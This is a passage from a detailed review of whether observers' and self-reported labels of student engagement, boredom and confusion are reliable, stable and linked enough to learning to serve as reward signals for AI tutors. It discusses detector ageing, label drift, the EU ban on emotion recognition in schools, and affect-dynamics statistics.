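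| Clips | People matched the label exactly | People were within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 42.0% | 82.5% |
| Rejected | 50.5% | 95.0% |

With only 50 clips, the difference could be due to chance, but the check does not support the idea that the model separates good labels from bad. The figures for being within one level are also less impressive than they look, because someone who always answered "Engaged" would be within one level of every label except "Not Engaged".

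The detector was 69% accurate on the full validation set, while the ten people were 46% accurate on their sample. The detector probably scored higher because it had learned the habits of the experts who made the original labels, not because it recognises engagement better than experienced people do.

Another dataset, PAFE, labels students as either focused or not focused, based on their self-reports, which experts then reviewed. When the vision-language model disagreed with a label, the detector matched the label only 17.5% of the time and matched the model in the remaining cases. Perhaps both gave the more common answer most of the time. But the same pattern would appear if students looked distracted and reported being focused. In that case the label would be more reliable than the two models' agreement, because the models judge by appearance and only the student knew whether they were focused.

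Vedernikov and colleagues never used the checks to replace a human label in training. If the model's rating differed by one level, they trained on a mixture of the two, so a clip labelled "Highly Engaged" might count as 80% "Highly Engaged" and 20% "Engaged". If the ratings differed by two or three levels, they assumed the model was wrong and kept the human label unchanged. This seems sensible given the model's accuracy, but it leaves the worst human errors uncorrected.

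The gains were small on EngageNet. Accuracy improved for three of six combinations of features, by at most 1.21 percentage points, or about 13 clips. The best detector's accuracy fell slightly, from 68.9% to 68.2%. On DREAMS, where students rated their own engagement, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose much more, in one case from 0.185 to 0.405. However, the original detector scored exactly 0.185 with four different sets of features, which suggests that it had learned nothing and was giving the same answer every time. The best score rose less, from 0.357 without the method to 0.434 with it.

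The researchers tested each detector against the original labels, so a correction that moved a wrong label towards the truth could lower the detector's score. The results therefore don't show that the method removes error from the labels. The method probably reduces disagreement near the boundaries between levels by applying one set of visible cues to everybody, but that could introduce a new error. Vedernikov and colleagues found that their detector still underrated students who followed the video quietly with little facial movement, whom the human experts had often labelled "Highly Engaged".

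Thiering and colleagues' remedy for the gender gap in DAiSEE raises the same question. They changed the training so that the detector relied less on features associated with gender, and its predictions for men and women then had almost the same distribution. This change is right if the labellers were biased, but it introduces an error if the women in the videos really were more engaged. A developer could find out which is true only by comparing the labels with something independent of them, such as the learners' own reports.

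These experiments used a small open vision-language model because privacy rules kept the researchers from uploading students' videos to commercial services. A stronger model might match the labels more often, but it would have the same problem.

### The EU's ban on emotion recognition in schools

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, which includes data about a person's face, body and behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published the same month, limit it to systems that use such data. They also list inferring students' interest and attention as a prohibited use, so a school couldn't avoid the ban by calling the output "engagement".

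According to the guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotions from the way a person types but not from the content of what they write, because text isn't biometric data. A tutor in a European school may therefore infer confusion from a learner's words, but not from a webcam or typing rhythm. Ordinary software logs are less clear-cut, because a count of hint requests doesn't look biometric but detailed keystroke timing does.

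The ban covers AI systems, so human observers can still label students' engagement and confusion by eye. A developer could train a text-only reward model on those labels, but couldn't use a camera-based detector in European classrooms to produce more.

### Text from tutoring conversations

A chat tutor often has only text to work with. Bad lighting doesn't affect text as it does camera footage, but learners choose what to write. A one-word answer like "both" in the bracket example reveals very little. Labels based on text therefore describe the confusion that learners put into words, which is narrower than the confusion an observer might notice.

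People don't always agree about text either. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) contains 16,851 messages that university students sent to ChatGPT during an artificial intelligence course, each labelled by its purpose, such as asking a question. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on the broad categories after discussing their disagreements and revising the instructions. When four annotators labelled new conversations without further discussion, their average kappa was only 0.58, so the higher figure seems to have depended on the conversations already discussed. A language model agreed with the annotators on these new conversations about as well as they agreed with each other, also at 0.58, but did slightly worse on narrower categories, at 0.49 against 0.54.

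In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a task closer to labelling confusion. The models sorted students' difficulties in school mathematics tutoring into five kinds, including uncertainty, gaps in understanding and procedural slips. Kappa was 0.52 to 0.60 between models and people, but 0.76 to 0.78 between models. Cohn and colleagues warn that agreement among models can be mistaken for correctness.

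People, rather than the models, may have made the mistakes. If everybody's errors were unrelated and kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, these figures would fit fairly accurate models and two people who agreed with each other at only about 0.56² / 0.77, or 0.41. If people agree better than that on the same conversations, the models must share errors that people don't make. Adding models to a vote would then help very little, and the Spearman–Brown estimate of 0.91 for the reliability of three such models would be too high.

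Some recent studies report much higher agreement between people and models, but how the researchers obtained the human labels matters a great deal. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), a language model labelled 230 messages from ten sessions with an AI tutor, and two people then confirmed or replaced every label. Against those reviewed labels, the model reached an average kappa of 0.84 for the type of message the student wrote. The researchers then used the model to label all 1,260 sessions.

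This check is lenient in the same way as DAiSEE's second check. Suppose the model labels 80% of messages correctly and the reviewers catch half of its mistakes. The model will then match the reviewed labels 90% of the time. The researchers also excluded rare and unreliable codes, which are usually the hard ones to label.

How people correct a model also depends on how reliable they think it is. Subramanya and colleagues had 29 people check a detector's engagement scores. Participants changed the scores more, mostly upwards, when the researchers told them beforehand that the detector had a poor record, even though the researchers hadn't altered the scores.

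*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for confusion. It compared a model's labels with independent human labels on 150 pairs of consecutive exchanges between students and an AI tutor. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.95 for confusion, far higher than observers have achieved from faces, and 0.87 for whether the student had understood. Agreement was probably high because a student who writes "I don't get this" leaves little room for interpretation. The result doesn't show how many students were confused but didn't write that they were. In earlier work outside education, people reading a text often disagreed with the writer about the writer's emotion.

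The same study also covers 1,718 cases in which a student had expressed confusion. The student's next message showed renewed confusion in 26% of these cases and understanding in 12%. In at least 62%, it showed neither, so a reward model that used only the text would have no direct evidence of whether the tutor's answer had helped.

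## How a label's meaning shifts between groups, settings and years

Construct drift is a change in what a label measures while its name stays the same. It can affect a reward model trained on classroom labels because the developer will use the model with learners nobody observed, in software that keeps changing, perhaps for years. Even if the labels were accurate where observers made them, "confused" may come to mean something else.

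Suppose an observer codes a learner as confused during twenty seconds of silence after the tutor's question about the bracket. Later silences that look the same may deserve, or receive, a different label for four reasons:

- The learners change. Students at another school go silent because they are typing the problem into a chatbot.
- The software changes. An update makes students wait before asking for a hint, so everyone goes silent more often.
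- The observers change. After months in classrooms, the observer has come to see long silences as concentration.
- The definition changes. The project merges frustration into confusion, so "confused" now also covers students who have given up.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) use three data-mining terms for how such changes appear in data. Suppose a detector uses long silences to predict whether a learner will be labelled confused. In covariate shift, long silences become more or less common, but the same silence still gets the same label. In label shift, confusion becomes more or less common, but confused learners behave as before. In concept drift, the same silence gets a different label.

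Suppose 100 of 1,000 tutor turns lead to a long silence, and observers code 60 of those silences as confused. If another 1,000 turns in a later year lead to 200 silences and observers code 120 as confused, that is covariate shift. If they lead to 100 silences but observers code only 30 as confused, that is concept drift, and a detector trained on the old data will predict a 60% chance of confusion for each silence when the observed rate is now 30%.

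These terms describe a pattern without identifying its cause. Chatbots, a hint delay or a different observer could each reduce the 60 to 30, and the data would look much the same. To find the cause, researchers have to change one of these while holding the others fixed.

### When the learners change

A 2014 study led by Jaclyn Ocumpaugh provided early evidence that detectors may not transfer between groups. It found that detectors trained on observers' codes failed to work across urban, suburban and rural students, according to *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025).

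*Using Past Data to Warm Start Active Machine Learning* (Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether developers should start from old labels when they begin work at a new school. The study simulated active learning, in which a program chooses which moments observers label next. Whether old labels of engaged concentration helped depended on how the program chose those moments and on whether the new school was urban or suburban.

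Two much larger studies are more encouraging. In *Time to Scale*, Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello (2019) built detectors of 18 states from 133,966 self-reports by 69,174 students, collected over a school year on Algebra Nation, an online mathematics platform. According to D'Mello and Jensen, the detectors used 22 generic features, such as pausing a video, from the five minutes before each report. The rank correlation between predictions and reports averaged 0.25. The algebra detectors also worked for 28,458 geometry students on the same platform.

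In *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*, Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) grouped 69,174 students by demographics and by how they used the platform. Affect detectors trained on one group did about as well on the others. Training a separate detector for each group gave only a small advantage.

The type of label may explain part of the contrast with the 2014 result. Algebra Nation's students labelled themselves, so no observer could misread an unfamiliar group. Sample size may also matter, because Jensen and colleagues found in simulations that training sets smaller than 1,500 gave unstable models, which makes a failure to transfer hard to interpret. Many classroom datasets are close to that limit, including Crystal Island's, for which observers recorded only 1,716 affect codes.

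The Algebra Nation results are also easy to overinterpret, because a detector with a correlation of 0.25 has little accuracy to lose, and a rank correlation doesn't change when all of a group's ratings shift by the same amount. If geometry students rated their confusion one point higher than algebra students would in the same situation, the order of their ratings would stay the same, and so would the correlation, but the detector's predictions would be a point too low on average. AUC wouldn't detect this error either. The error would cancel out when a developer compares several possible turns for one learner, but not when the developer sets a cut-off for "confused" or compares groups.

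Nasiar and colleagues sorted students into smaller groups by how they described themselves when asked "Who am I?" twenty times. BROMP observers had coded these middle-school students while they used MATHia, Carnegie Learning's mathematics software. The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for students who described themselves as boys and 0.62 for those who described themselves as girls. Its AUC was 0.55 for students who named one West African nationality and 0.66 for those who named other backgrounds.

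These gaps may be noise, because only 13 students described themselves as boys. If these boys matched the study's averages of about five codes per student and 13% of codes for confusion, they supplied about nine moments coded as confused. The standard error of their AUC would then be roughly 0.10, as large as the gap itself. Nasiar and colleagues treat such differences as a reason to run larger studies, not as proof of bias.

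Even a real gap could mean either that the detector misreads some students' logs or that the observers misread the students.

Learners in the same schools can also change over time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that when students get answers from generative AI, their response times and errors no longer reflect what they know. In data from ALEKS, an adaptive mathematics platform, the study found a cumulative 25% fall in the odds of retention on randomly assigned test items. The researchers didn't observe AI use directly, so they can't link a particular student's AI use to later forgetting. If they are right, a detector trained on older logs could wrongly classify a pasted answer as fluent work.

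### When the software changes

In 2005, MATHia was still called Cognitive Tutor. Levin, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, trained detectors of gaming the system on 18,737 labelled clips from that period and tested them on 594 clips from 2021. The coders in both periods read short stretches of the software's log and decided whether the student was gaming, for instance by typing 1, 2, 3 and so on until the software accepted a number. An erratum by Levin and colleagues clarifies that a clip lasted eight actions or 20 seconds, whichever came first. The AUCs were:

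| Type of model | 2005 detector on 2021 clips | 2005 detector on 2005 clips | 2021 detector on 2021 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.716 | 0.736 | 0.738 |
| Random forest | 0.509 | 0.784 | 0.929 |
| Neural network | 0.398 | 0.649 | 0.879 |
| XGBoost | 0.333 | 0.763 | 0.921 |

The old decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no rules, still worked after 16 years. XGBoost, which combines many such trees, did worse than guessing. Its AUC was 0.333, meaning it ranked a gaming clip below a non-gaming clip two times out of three. Only 31 of the new clips showed gaming, but the standard error is still only about 0.04, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversed ranking.

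XGBoost outperformed the decision tree within each period, so a developer who tested both only on new students from the same year would have chosen the model that held up less well in later years.

The old XGBoost model relied heavily on how the software classified answers. Cognitive Tutor separated mistakes it recognised, such as common misconceptions, from other mistakes, which were more likely to be guesses. The list of recognised mistakes has since changed, so the same wrong answer could now fall into a different category. By 2021, students also had to wait a few seconds between hints, and the software no longer treated a request for a first hint as a wrong answer.

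The students had also changed over the same period, so Levin and colleagues couldn't tell which change had caused the problem. They suggest labelling clips just before and just after a single design change.

This kind of failure can also occur without a sixteen-year gap. In *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations*, Huang, Dang and colleagues (2023) applied a previously validated gaming detector across the conditions of experiments with an algebra tutor. The gaming it detected was not associated with reduced learning, although other studies have often found that association. They suspected that differences in context between and within the conditions were the reason, and built a new model to account for them.

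Face-based detectors don't depend on a product's logs, but researchers have tested them over much shorter periods. In *Temporal Generalizability of Face-Based Affect Detection in Noisy Classroom Environments*, Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues trained detectors on data from one day and tested them on different students from another day. The average AUC was 0.658, compared with 0.667 when training and testing data came from the same day. This suggests that the detectors can handle daily changes in lighting and seating, but the study didn't test whether they remain accurate over years.

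The study by Lee and colleagues is a useful comparison because its labels need no human judgment. Knowledge-tracing models predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and the software marks the answer. If such a model loses accuracy, the cause is probably a change in the learners or the software, because no human rater's standards could have shifted.

Lee and colleagues trained five models on data from one school year and tested them on later years, covering 2019–20 to 2023–24. All five performed worse on the later years. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s, dropped by about 0.03 in AUC, while the largest model, a neural network with 12.4 million parameters, dropped by about 0.17.

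Lee and colleagues found that performance declined fastest over time in the more complex models, which used a technique called attention. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a network with 734,000 parameters declined less than one with 263,000. The model that declined most took individual exercises as its input instead of skills, so it may have learned details of the exercises that were common in its training year. The platform's users also changed a great deal. Its filtered data covered 437,500 students in 2020–21 and 50,896 in 2023–24.

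Neither ageing study tested detectors of engagement or confusion. A reward model built on a language model would be far larger than any of these models, but it would also have learned from much more varied text, which might make it depend less on the quirks of one product. The tutor is part of the software, so training it to behave differently also changes the software.

### When the observers change

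People learn to read others' feelings within a culture, so Ocumpaugh and colleagues recommend that BROMP observers have a background similar to the students'. When they introduce the procedure in a new country, only observers native to that country establish the first measurements of agreement.

Observers from elsewhere can try to qualify later, but they sometimes fail the agreement check for affect. When Ocumpaugh and colleagues wrote the manual, only three of the nearly 130 certified observers worldwide had qualified outside their native country. The manual cites evidence that people are less reliable at judging emotions in still photographs of unfamiliar groups, and that moving images and more contact with the group may help. A developer who sends clips to an international crowd of workers gives up the safeguard of local observers.

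The certification test can catch this kind of mismatch before labelling starts, but not a change that happens afterwards. Suppose a certified observer codes 13% of moments as confused in September and 7% in May. The students may have become less confused, or the observer may have started to require stronger signs of confusion, and the codes alone would look the same either way.

Comparing observers' codes during the study could help detect drift, but the data often don't allow it. Nasiar and colleagues' observers followed the BROMP manual's advice not to code the same student at the same time, which produces more codes but no pairs to compare. Even a fresh agreement test can fail to detect drift if two observers who work together have drifted in the same direction, because they will still agree. The manual also advises rereading the guidelines, which may reduce drift but doesn't measure it.

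The gaming study by Levin and colleagues has a similar gap, because it did not measure whether its coders agreed with the coders of the older data. Its two coders reached a kappa of 0.62 with each other on 60 clips from 2021, and one of them then labelled the rest. The decision tree, trained on the old labels, predicted the new ones with an AUC of 0.716, which is some indirect evidence that the two sets of coders meant at least partly the same thing by gaming.

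### When the definition changes

"Flow" is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity. In the 2006 AutoTutor study, judges could choose between flow and neutral. BROMP's usual list has engaged concentration instead of flow, and it has no neutral category. Ocumpaugh and colleagues cite Csikszentmihalyi when they link engaged concentration to learning, but their instructions require much less than complete absorption. For example, when hair covers a student's face, the observer can code engaged concentration if the student's body language suggests suitable engagement with the material.

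BROMP observers therefore probably record engaged concentration during quiet, ordinary work that an AutoTutor judge could have called neutral. This may be one reason the category is so common, making up 71% of affect codes in MATHia, 78% in Physics Playground and 82% in Crystal Island. Findings about flow may not apply to all of those moments.

Researchers sometimes change their labels because the learners differ. When the BROMP team adapted the procedure for India, local researchers advised that people there consider it inappropriate to express frustration, so observers would rarely see it. Observers in India code contempt instead. If a developer combined Indian and American data and treated the missing frustration code as no frustration, the reward model would learn that tutors never frustrate Indian students. Renaming contempt as frustration wouldn't fix this unless the two followed the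 same kinds of tutor turn.

Other schemes merge categories. Aslan and colleagues let Confused include frustration, citing an argument that frustration is a stronger level of confusion. What a merged label means then depends on how common each state is. BROMP observers coded the two separately in three of the studies, which makes it possible to calculate what a merged label would have contained:

| Software | Confusion | Frustration | Frustration as a share of the merged label |
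|---|---|---|---|
| MATHia | 13.1% | 5.1% | 28% |
| Crystal Island | 6.6% | 5.1% | 44% |
| Physics Playground | 2.3% | 13.5% | 85% |

A merged "confused" label would mostly mean confusion in MATHia and mostly frustration in Physics Playground, so a tutor penalised for it would learn to avoid different things in each. Aslan and colleagues' Satisfied label also includes neutral, so a reward model trained on it couldn't tell a turn that pleased a learner from one that left them indifferent.

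Researchers might try to avoid these problems by rating valence and arousal and converting the ratings into states later. The circumplex model, a widely used map of emotions, places each emotion on these two dimensions. Aslan and colleagues expected Satisfied to be positive, Bored to be negative with low arousal, and Confused to be negative with high arousal. The same experts labelled the same recordings both ways, so only the definition changed.

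The experts' labels didn't fit the map. They rated only 3.3% of Confused moments as high arousal. They rated 99% of Satisfied moments as positive, as expected, but only 41% of Bored or Confused moments as negative. Searching for moments with negative valence and high arousal would have found only 2% of the Confused moments.

The definitions partly explain this. A student had to seem very dynamic, reactive and expressive to count as highly aroused, and the analysis combined medium arousal with low. A confused student who frowned and fidgeted a little could therefore end up in the low group. Positive valence included neutral, so a student who was puzzled but not upset could count as positive.

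The map may also be wrong about confusion in classrooms. When seventh-graders placed emotion words on a chart for Wixon and colleagues, they put "confused" slightly on the sleepy side, on average. But some of the expected pattern remained, since high arousal was more common in Confused moments than in Bored (2.2%) or Satisfied (0.2%) ones.

### Checks for each kind of change

A useful check varies one of the four things and holds the other three as steady as possible:

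| What may have changed | Comparison | Sign of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | The same observers label a sample from the old group and the new one, in the same software | The detector's AUC falls, or its average prediction no longer matches the share of moments that observers label |
| Software | A random half of the students get the update, and coders don't know which half | The same behaviour gets different labels in the two versions |
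| Observers | Observers relabel old recordings, mixed in with new ones | Their labels for the old recordings shift in one direction |
| Definition | The same observers label the same recordings under both definitions | Moments move between categories in a consistent way |

The check on learners needs both measures because AUC can't detect a uniform shift. It also needs observers who know the new group, because otherwise a failure could be the observers' error rather than the detector's. A developer who expects to change the definition should store the most detailed codes available and merge them later if needed, because separating confusion from frustration after storing them as one code requires going back to the recordings.

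When checking whether an observer's standards have drifted, the direction of the label changes matters more than their number. Suppose an observer labels 40 of 200 recorded clips as confused in September, then relabels all 200 in May, and 30 labels change. If 15 clips lose the "confused" label and 15 gain it, the observer is inconsistent but hasn't drifted. If 25 lose it and only 5 gain it, the observer now labels half as many of the same clips as confused. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 3,000 times.

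Kappa between the September and May labels would be 0.53 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. Both values are ordinary for affect labels, so no one would be alarmed by either. BROMP observers work live and can't replay a lesson, so their project would have to record some sessions. It could also occasionally bring in a certified observer from another project to code some of the same students at the same time.

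## Whether engagement and confusion labels track learning

A label could keep the same meaning for years and still make a poor reward, because students might not learn more from a tutor that raised it. The direct test would be to randomly assign students to tutors that leave them more or less engaged or confused, then test what they know. Most of the evidence is weaker, because researchers usually add up each student's labels over a session or a school year and correlate the total with a test score.

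### Engagement, boredom and test scores

Whitehill and colleagues compared engagement labels with test scores for 21 students, who spent 35 minutes on games meant to train reasoning and memory. In tests before and after the games, each student had three minutes to find as many valid sets of three cards as possible. The share of video frames in which a student looked very engaged (level 4) correlated with post-test scores at 0.47. Pre-test scores correlated with post-test scores at 0.44, so labels based on students' faces predicted the final score about as well as the earlier test did.

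However, the same labels correlated even more strongly, at 0.57, with the pre-test, which students took before the labelled session began. The labels were partly picking out students who were already good at the game. A partial correlation removes the part of the link that the pre-test can account for:

(0.47 − 0.57 × 0.44) / √((1 − 0.57²) × (1 − 0.44²)) ≈ 0.30

Whitehill and colleagues report 0.29 from the unrounded data, which is not statistically significant. With 21 students, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.65. The output of their automatic detector correlated at 0.64 with the pre-test and 0.27 with the post-test, and the same formula gives a lower partial correlation of about −0.02.

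They also found no significant link between engagement and improvement, although students found 2.8 more sets on average after training. They suspect a ceiling effect, since going from 10 sets to 11 may be harder than going from 1 to 2. They tried many ways of rescaling the scores and found one that gave a correlation of 0.44, but they warn against taking it at face value. Almost no students were disengaged for long, which also makes any effect of disengagement hard to detect.

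Only the share of frames at level 4 correlated positively with post-test scores. The correlation for level 3 was −0.40, which was not significant. It was negative partly because students with more frames at level 3 had fewer left for level 4. A developer who counted both levels as "engaged" would lose the only distinction associated with higher scores.

In the Crystal Island study, *Says Who?*, the outcome was improvement itself. The researchers used a normalized learning gain, which for students who improved is the share of the available marks they gained. On the 17-point test, a student who went from 8 to 11 and one who went from 14 to 15 both gained a third of what was left. For the 46 students with a learning gain, the correlations with the two sets of detectors were:

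| State | Detectors trained on observers' codes | Detectors trained on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | −0.39 | −0.23 |
| Engaged concentration / focused | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Delight / happy | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Frustration | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Confusion | −0.21 | −0.03 |

Only the −0.39 correlation between boredom and learning gains remained significant after *Says Who?* corrected for testing several states, and its margin of error runs from about −0.6 to −0.1. Learning gains account for where students started but not for other differences between them. The boredom detector also correlated at −0.27 with interest in the subject, so students who were less interested in microbiology may have been both more bored and less inclined to learn it.

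In *Affective States and State Tests*, Pardos, Baker and colleagues (2014) ran detectors over a school year of logs from ASSISTments, a mathematics platform, and compared the results with end-of-year state exam scores. Engaged concentration and, to their surprise, frustration were both associated with higher scores. Boredom was associated with lower scores when students were solving problems, but with higher scores during scaffolding, when the software breaks a problem into smaller steps. Perhaps strong students who had made a careless mistake found the extra steps tedious.

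These correlations are with final scores, not improvement, so they don't separate what students learned during the year from what they already knew in September. Pardos and colleagues also built a model that predicted exam scores well from affect, disengaged behaviour and performance in the software, but performance alone could account for much of that accuracy.

The time order is clearer in *Momentary measures of emotions during technology-enhanced learning prospectively predict standardized test scores* (D'Mello, Moulder and Jensen, 2024). Emotions measured during learning predicted scores on later tests in both of the large groups of students studied. The test scores can't have caused the earlier emotions, but a student's prior achievement could affect both.

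When studies find a link between engagement and learning outcomes, it is consistently positive. Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *How does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?*, reviewed 39 papers that compared specific affective states with an outcome measured outside the software, usually a test. Of the 26 that covered engagement, 11 found a positive relationship, seven found none, eight found a mix of positive and null results, and none found a negative relationship. The link may also last, since *From Reaction to Anticipation* cites work by San Pedro and colleagues in which engaged concentration in ASSISTments predicted who later went to college.

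Some of the mixed results point to the same problem as the pre-test in Whitehill and colleagues' study. In three of the eight, engagement was positively linked to the outcome when the researchers analyzed it alone, but not in a fuller statistical model.

### Comparing students and comparing tutors

All of these correlations compare students with other students. A reward model compares several possible turns for the same student, and the two comparisons can point in opposite directions. Suppose two tutors each teach a group of stronger and weaker students:

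| | Turns followed by confusion | Average gain in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A, stronger students | 10% | 6 |
| Tutor A, weaker students | 30% | 2 |
| Tutor B, stronger students | 20% | 8 |
| Tutor B, weaker students | 40% | 4 |

With each tutor, students who are confused more often learn less, and the correlation across all four groups is also negative. Yet every student learns more with Tutor B than with Tutor A, despite being confused more often. A developer who penalised confusion because of the negative correlation would end up with Tutor A.

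*Emotions in Action* (Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Richey and colleagues on erroneous examples, which are worked solutions that contain mistakes. Students who showed more confusion and frustration did worse on tests. But students who studied the erroneous examples showed more of both and did better, so the better teaching method also raised the confusion and frustration labels.

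The same could be true of engagement in the other direction. A tutor could use jokes or praise to make a learner look more engaged without explaining anything better, and the positive correlations above would not show this.

### Why the sign for confusion is uncertain

For confusion, researchers don't even agree on the direction of the correlation. Karumbaiah and colleagues' review gives these counts:

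| Relationship with the outcome | Studies of engagement | Studies of confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 11 | 5 |
| Positive in some analyses, none in others | 8 | 0 |
| None | 7 | 7 |
| Positive in some analyses, negative in others | 0 | 3 |
| Negative in some analyses, none in others | 0 | 3 |
| Negative | 0 | 2 |

Counting studies this way gives small and large studies equal weight, and "none" may only mean that a study had too few students to detect a relationship. But the split is hard to explain by sample size alone, because small samples wouldn't normally produce significant results in both directions.

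The idea that confusion helps learning goes back to the earliest paper in the review, *Affect and Learning*, by Craig, Graesser and colleagues (2004), which found that learners who were more confused while working with AutoTutor learned more. According to Karumbaiah and colleagues, results since then have tended to be worse in classrooms than in laboratories. A laboratory session is short and the learner usually stays to the end, while a confused student in a classroom can turn to a neighbour or give up.

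The link between confusion and learning may also depend on whether the software is helping the student, but studies disagree about how. Pardos and colleagues found that confusion, like boredom, went with lower exam scores during ordinary problem solving and higher scores during scaffolding. (*From Reaction to Anticipation* mentions only the negative link.) Another study in the review found a negative relationship when students had scaffolds and none when they didn't. A rule such as "reward confusion when the tutor is helping" would therefore rest on one result and contradict another.

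The studies also measured different things. Some coded confusion from a puzzled face or gesture, and others from signs of struggle such as repeated errors. A student who keeps making errors is likely to do badly on a test of the same material whether or not confusion harms learning.

Experiments that cause confusion avoid some of these problems. In *Confusion Can Be Beneficial for Learning* (2014), D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues reported two such experiments, in which an animated tutor and fellow student contradicted each other. Learners whom the contradictions confused did substantially better on later tests, including tests that applied the ideas to new cases. The contradictions made no difference to the other learners.

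This is good evidence that confusion needn't harm learning, but weaker evidence that it helps. The researchers assigned the contradictions at random, but not the confusion. Learners have to follow an argument to notice that it contradicts itself, so those who became confused may have been more attentive.

Learners' reports of confusion barely changed after a contradiction, and the researchers inferred confusion from the answers learners gave straight afterwards. A reward model trained on the self-reports could therefore have missed most of the confusion that went with learning.

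### Resolved and prolonged confusion

Many researchers explain the conflicting results by whether learners resolve their confusion. Lee, Rodrigo and colleagues (2011) made this idea precise in a study of beginning programmers. They divided the students' logs into 20-second clips and coded confusion when students made repeated errors. They called confusion "resolved" if at least two clips without confusion followed it, and "prolonged" if it lasted at least three clips. Resolved confusion was associated with better results, and prolonged confusion with worse ones.

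These definitions are less clear-cut than they sound. If a student is confused for a minute and then works out the answer, the confusion counts as both prolonged and resolved. It also counts as both if the student gives up, because the confusion has ended even though the student hasn't understood the answer.

Zhongxiu Liu and colleagues (2013) repeated the analysis with detectors that separated confusion from frustration, in case the earlier work had mixed them up. Brief episodes were again associated with greater learning. But the association seemed stronger for frustration than for confusion, and was strongest when the researchers combined the two. If so, how long a learner struggles may matter more than whether an observer labels the struggle confusion or frustration.

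What students do while confused is also related to how much they learn. Zambrano and colleagues studied what 122 students did when confused in the game Crystal Island. Testing hypotheses, organising findings with the game's tools and skimming the reading material for an answer were associated with more learning or motivation, while wandering around the island was associated with less knowledge and motivation. They also cite an earlier study of the game by Sabourin and Lester, which found that students who kept working on the science after reporting confusion learned more than those who went exploring. Among frustrated students, however, those who took a break seemed to do better.

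In Crystal Island, students with more clips that both the self-report and observer-based detectors labelled confused had lower learning gains (a correlation of −0.40). For clips that the self-report detector labelled confused but the observer-based detector labelled concentrating, the correlation was close to zero (0.11). Confusion that is visible to observers may be the more serious kind. But only 20 students had any clips that both detectors labelled confused. If those students were spread evenly, only seven or eight were among the 46 with a learning gain, so the −0.40 could depend on very few students.

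### Where confusion leads

D'Mello and Graesser set out the best-known account of these paths in 2012. In their model, an engaged learner who meets an obstacle becomes confused. If the learner gets past the obstacle, engagement returns. If not, the learner becomes frustrated and, if the frustration lasts, bored. They also included steps from frustration back to confusion and from boredom to frustration, but explained these less fully.

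If the model were right, a developer could treat confusion as a fork and reward the tutor for steering learners back to engagement. To test it, researchers have mostly used a statistic called L, which measures whether one state follows another more often than its overall frequency would predict:

L = (P(next state | current state) − P(next state)) / (1 − P(next state))

If frustration makes up 20% of all next states but follows 25% of confused moments, L is (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.06. Researchers took any value reliably above 0 to mean that the transition was more common than chance.

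Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues, in *A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning*, showed that L can be above 0 even when learners move between states at random. D'Mello and Graesser had dropped cases in which a learner stayed in the same state, in order to focus on changes. With four equally common states, a learner who has to change has three options, each with a probability of 1/3, while each state still makes up 1/4 of all next states. The chance value of L is then (1/3 − 1/4) / (3/4), or 0.11. One of D'Mello and Graesser's studies reported an L of 0.060 from confusion to frustration as evidence for the model, but this is below 0.11, so the transition was less common than expected by chance. The same was true of six of the other ten significant transitions in their two studies.

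Karumbaiah and colleagues then applied the correction to 12 datasets, five from the United States and seven from the Philippines. The results for the six predicted transitions, compared with chance, were:

| Predicted transition | All 12 datasets | United States | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged to confused | More common | More common | Less common |
| Confused to engaged | No clear difference | More common | Less common |
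| Confused to frustrated | Less common | Less common | Less common |
| Frustrated to bored | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Frustrated to confused | Less common | No clear difference | Less common |
| Bored to frustrated | Less common | No clear difference | Less common |

American students seemed to move back and forth between engagement and confusion, as the model predicts. Neither country's combined results supported the path through frustration to boredom.

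Two problems make this weaker evidence against the model than it looks. First, the corrected chance value of 0.11 is correct only if all states are equally common, but observers code engaged concentration most of the time. Suppose a learner is engaged 70% of the time and confused, frustrated and bored 10% each, and moves between states at random. After dropping the cases without a change, L is about 0.18 from engaged to confused and −0.09 from confused to frustrated. Compared with 0.11, the first transition looks more common than chance and the second less common, which matches the pattern in the table even though the learner moves at random.

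The other problem is timing. Most of the data came from BROMP observers, and in several of the studies they returned to a student only about every three minutes. A learner could go from confused to frustrated to bored between two visits, and the record would show a jump from confusion to boredom.

Physics Playground is a useful exception, because observers there coded each student about once a minute. Students in that dataset went from confusion to frustration, and from frustration to boredom, more often than chance. In *The Implications of a Subtle Difference in the Calculation of Affect Dynamics*, Karumbaiah, Andres and colleagues found the same two transitions when they kept the cases where a student's state did not change, which avoids the problem with L. But students went from engaged to confused less often than chance, so even this dataset supports only part of the model.

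### How long confusion lasts

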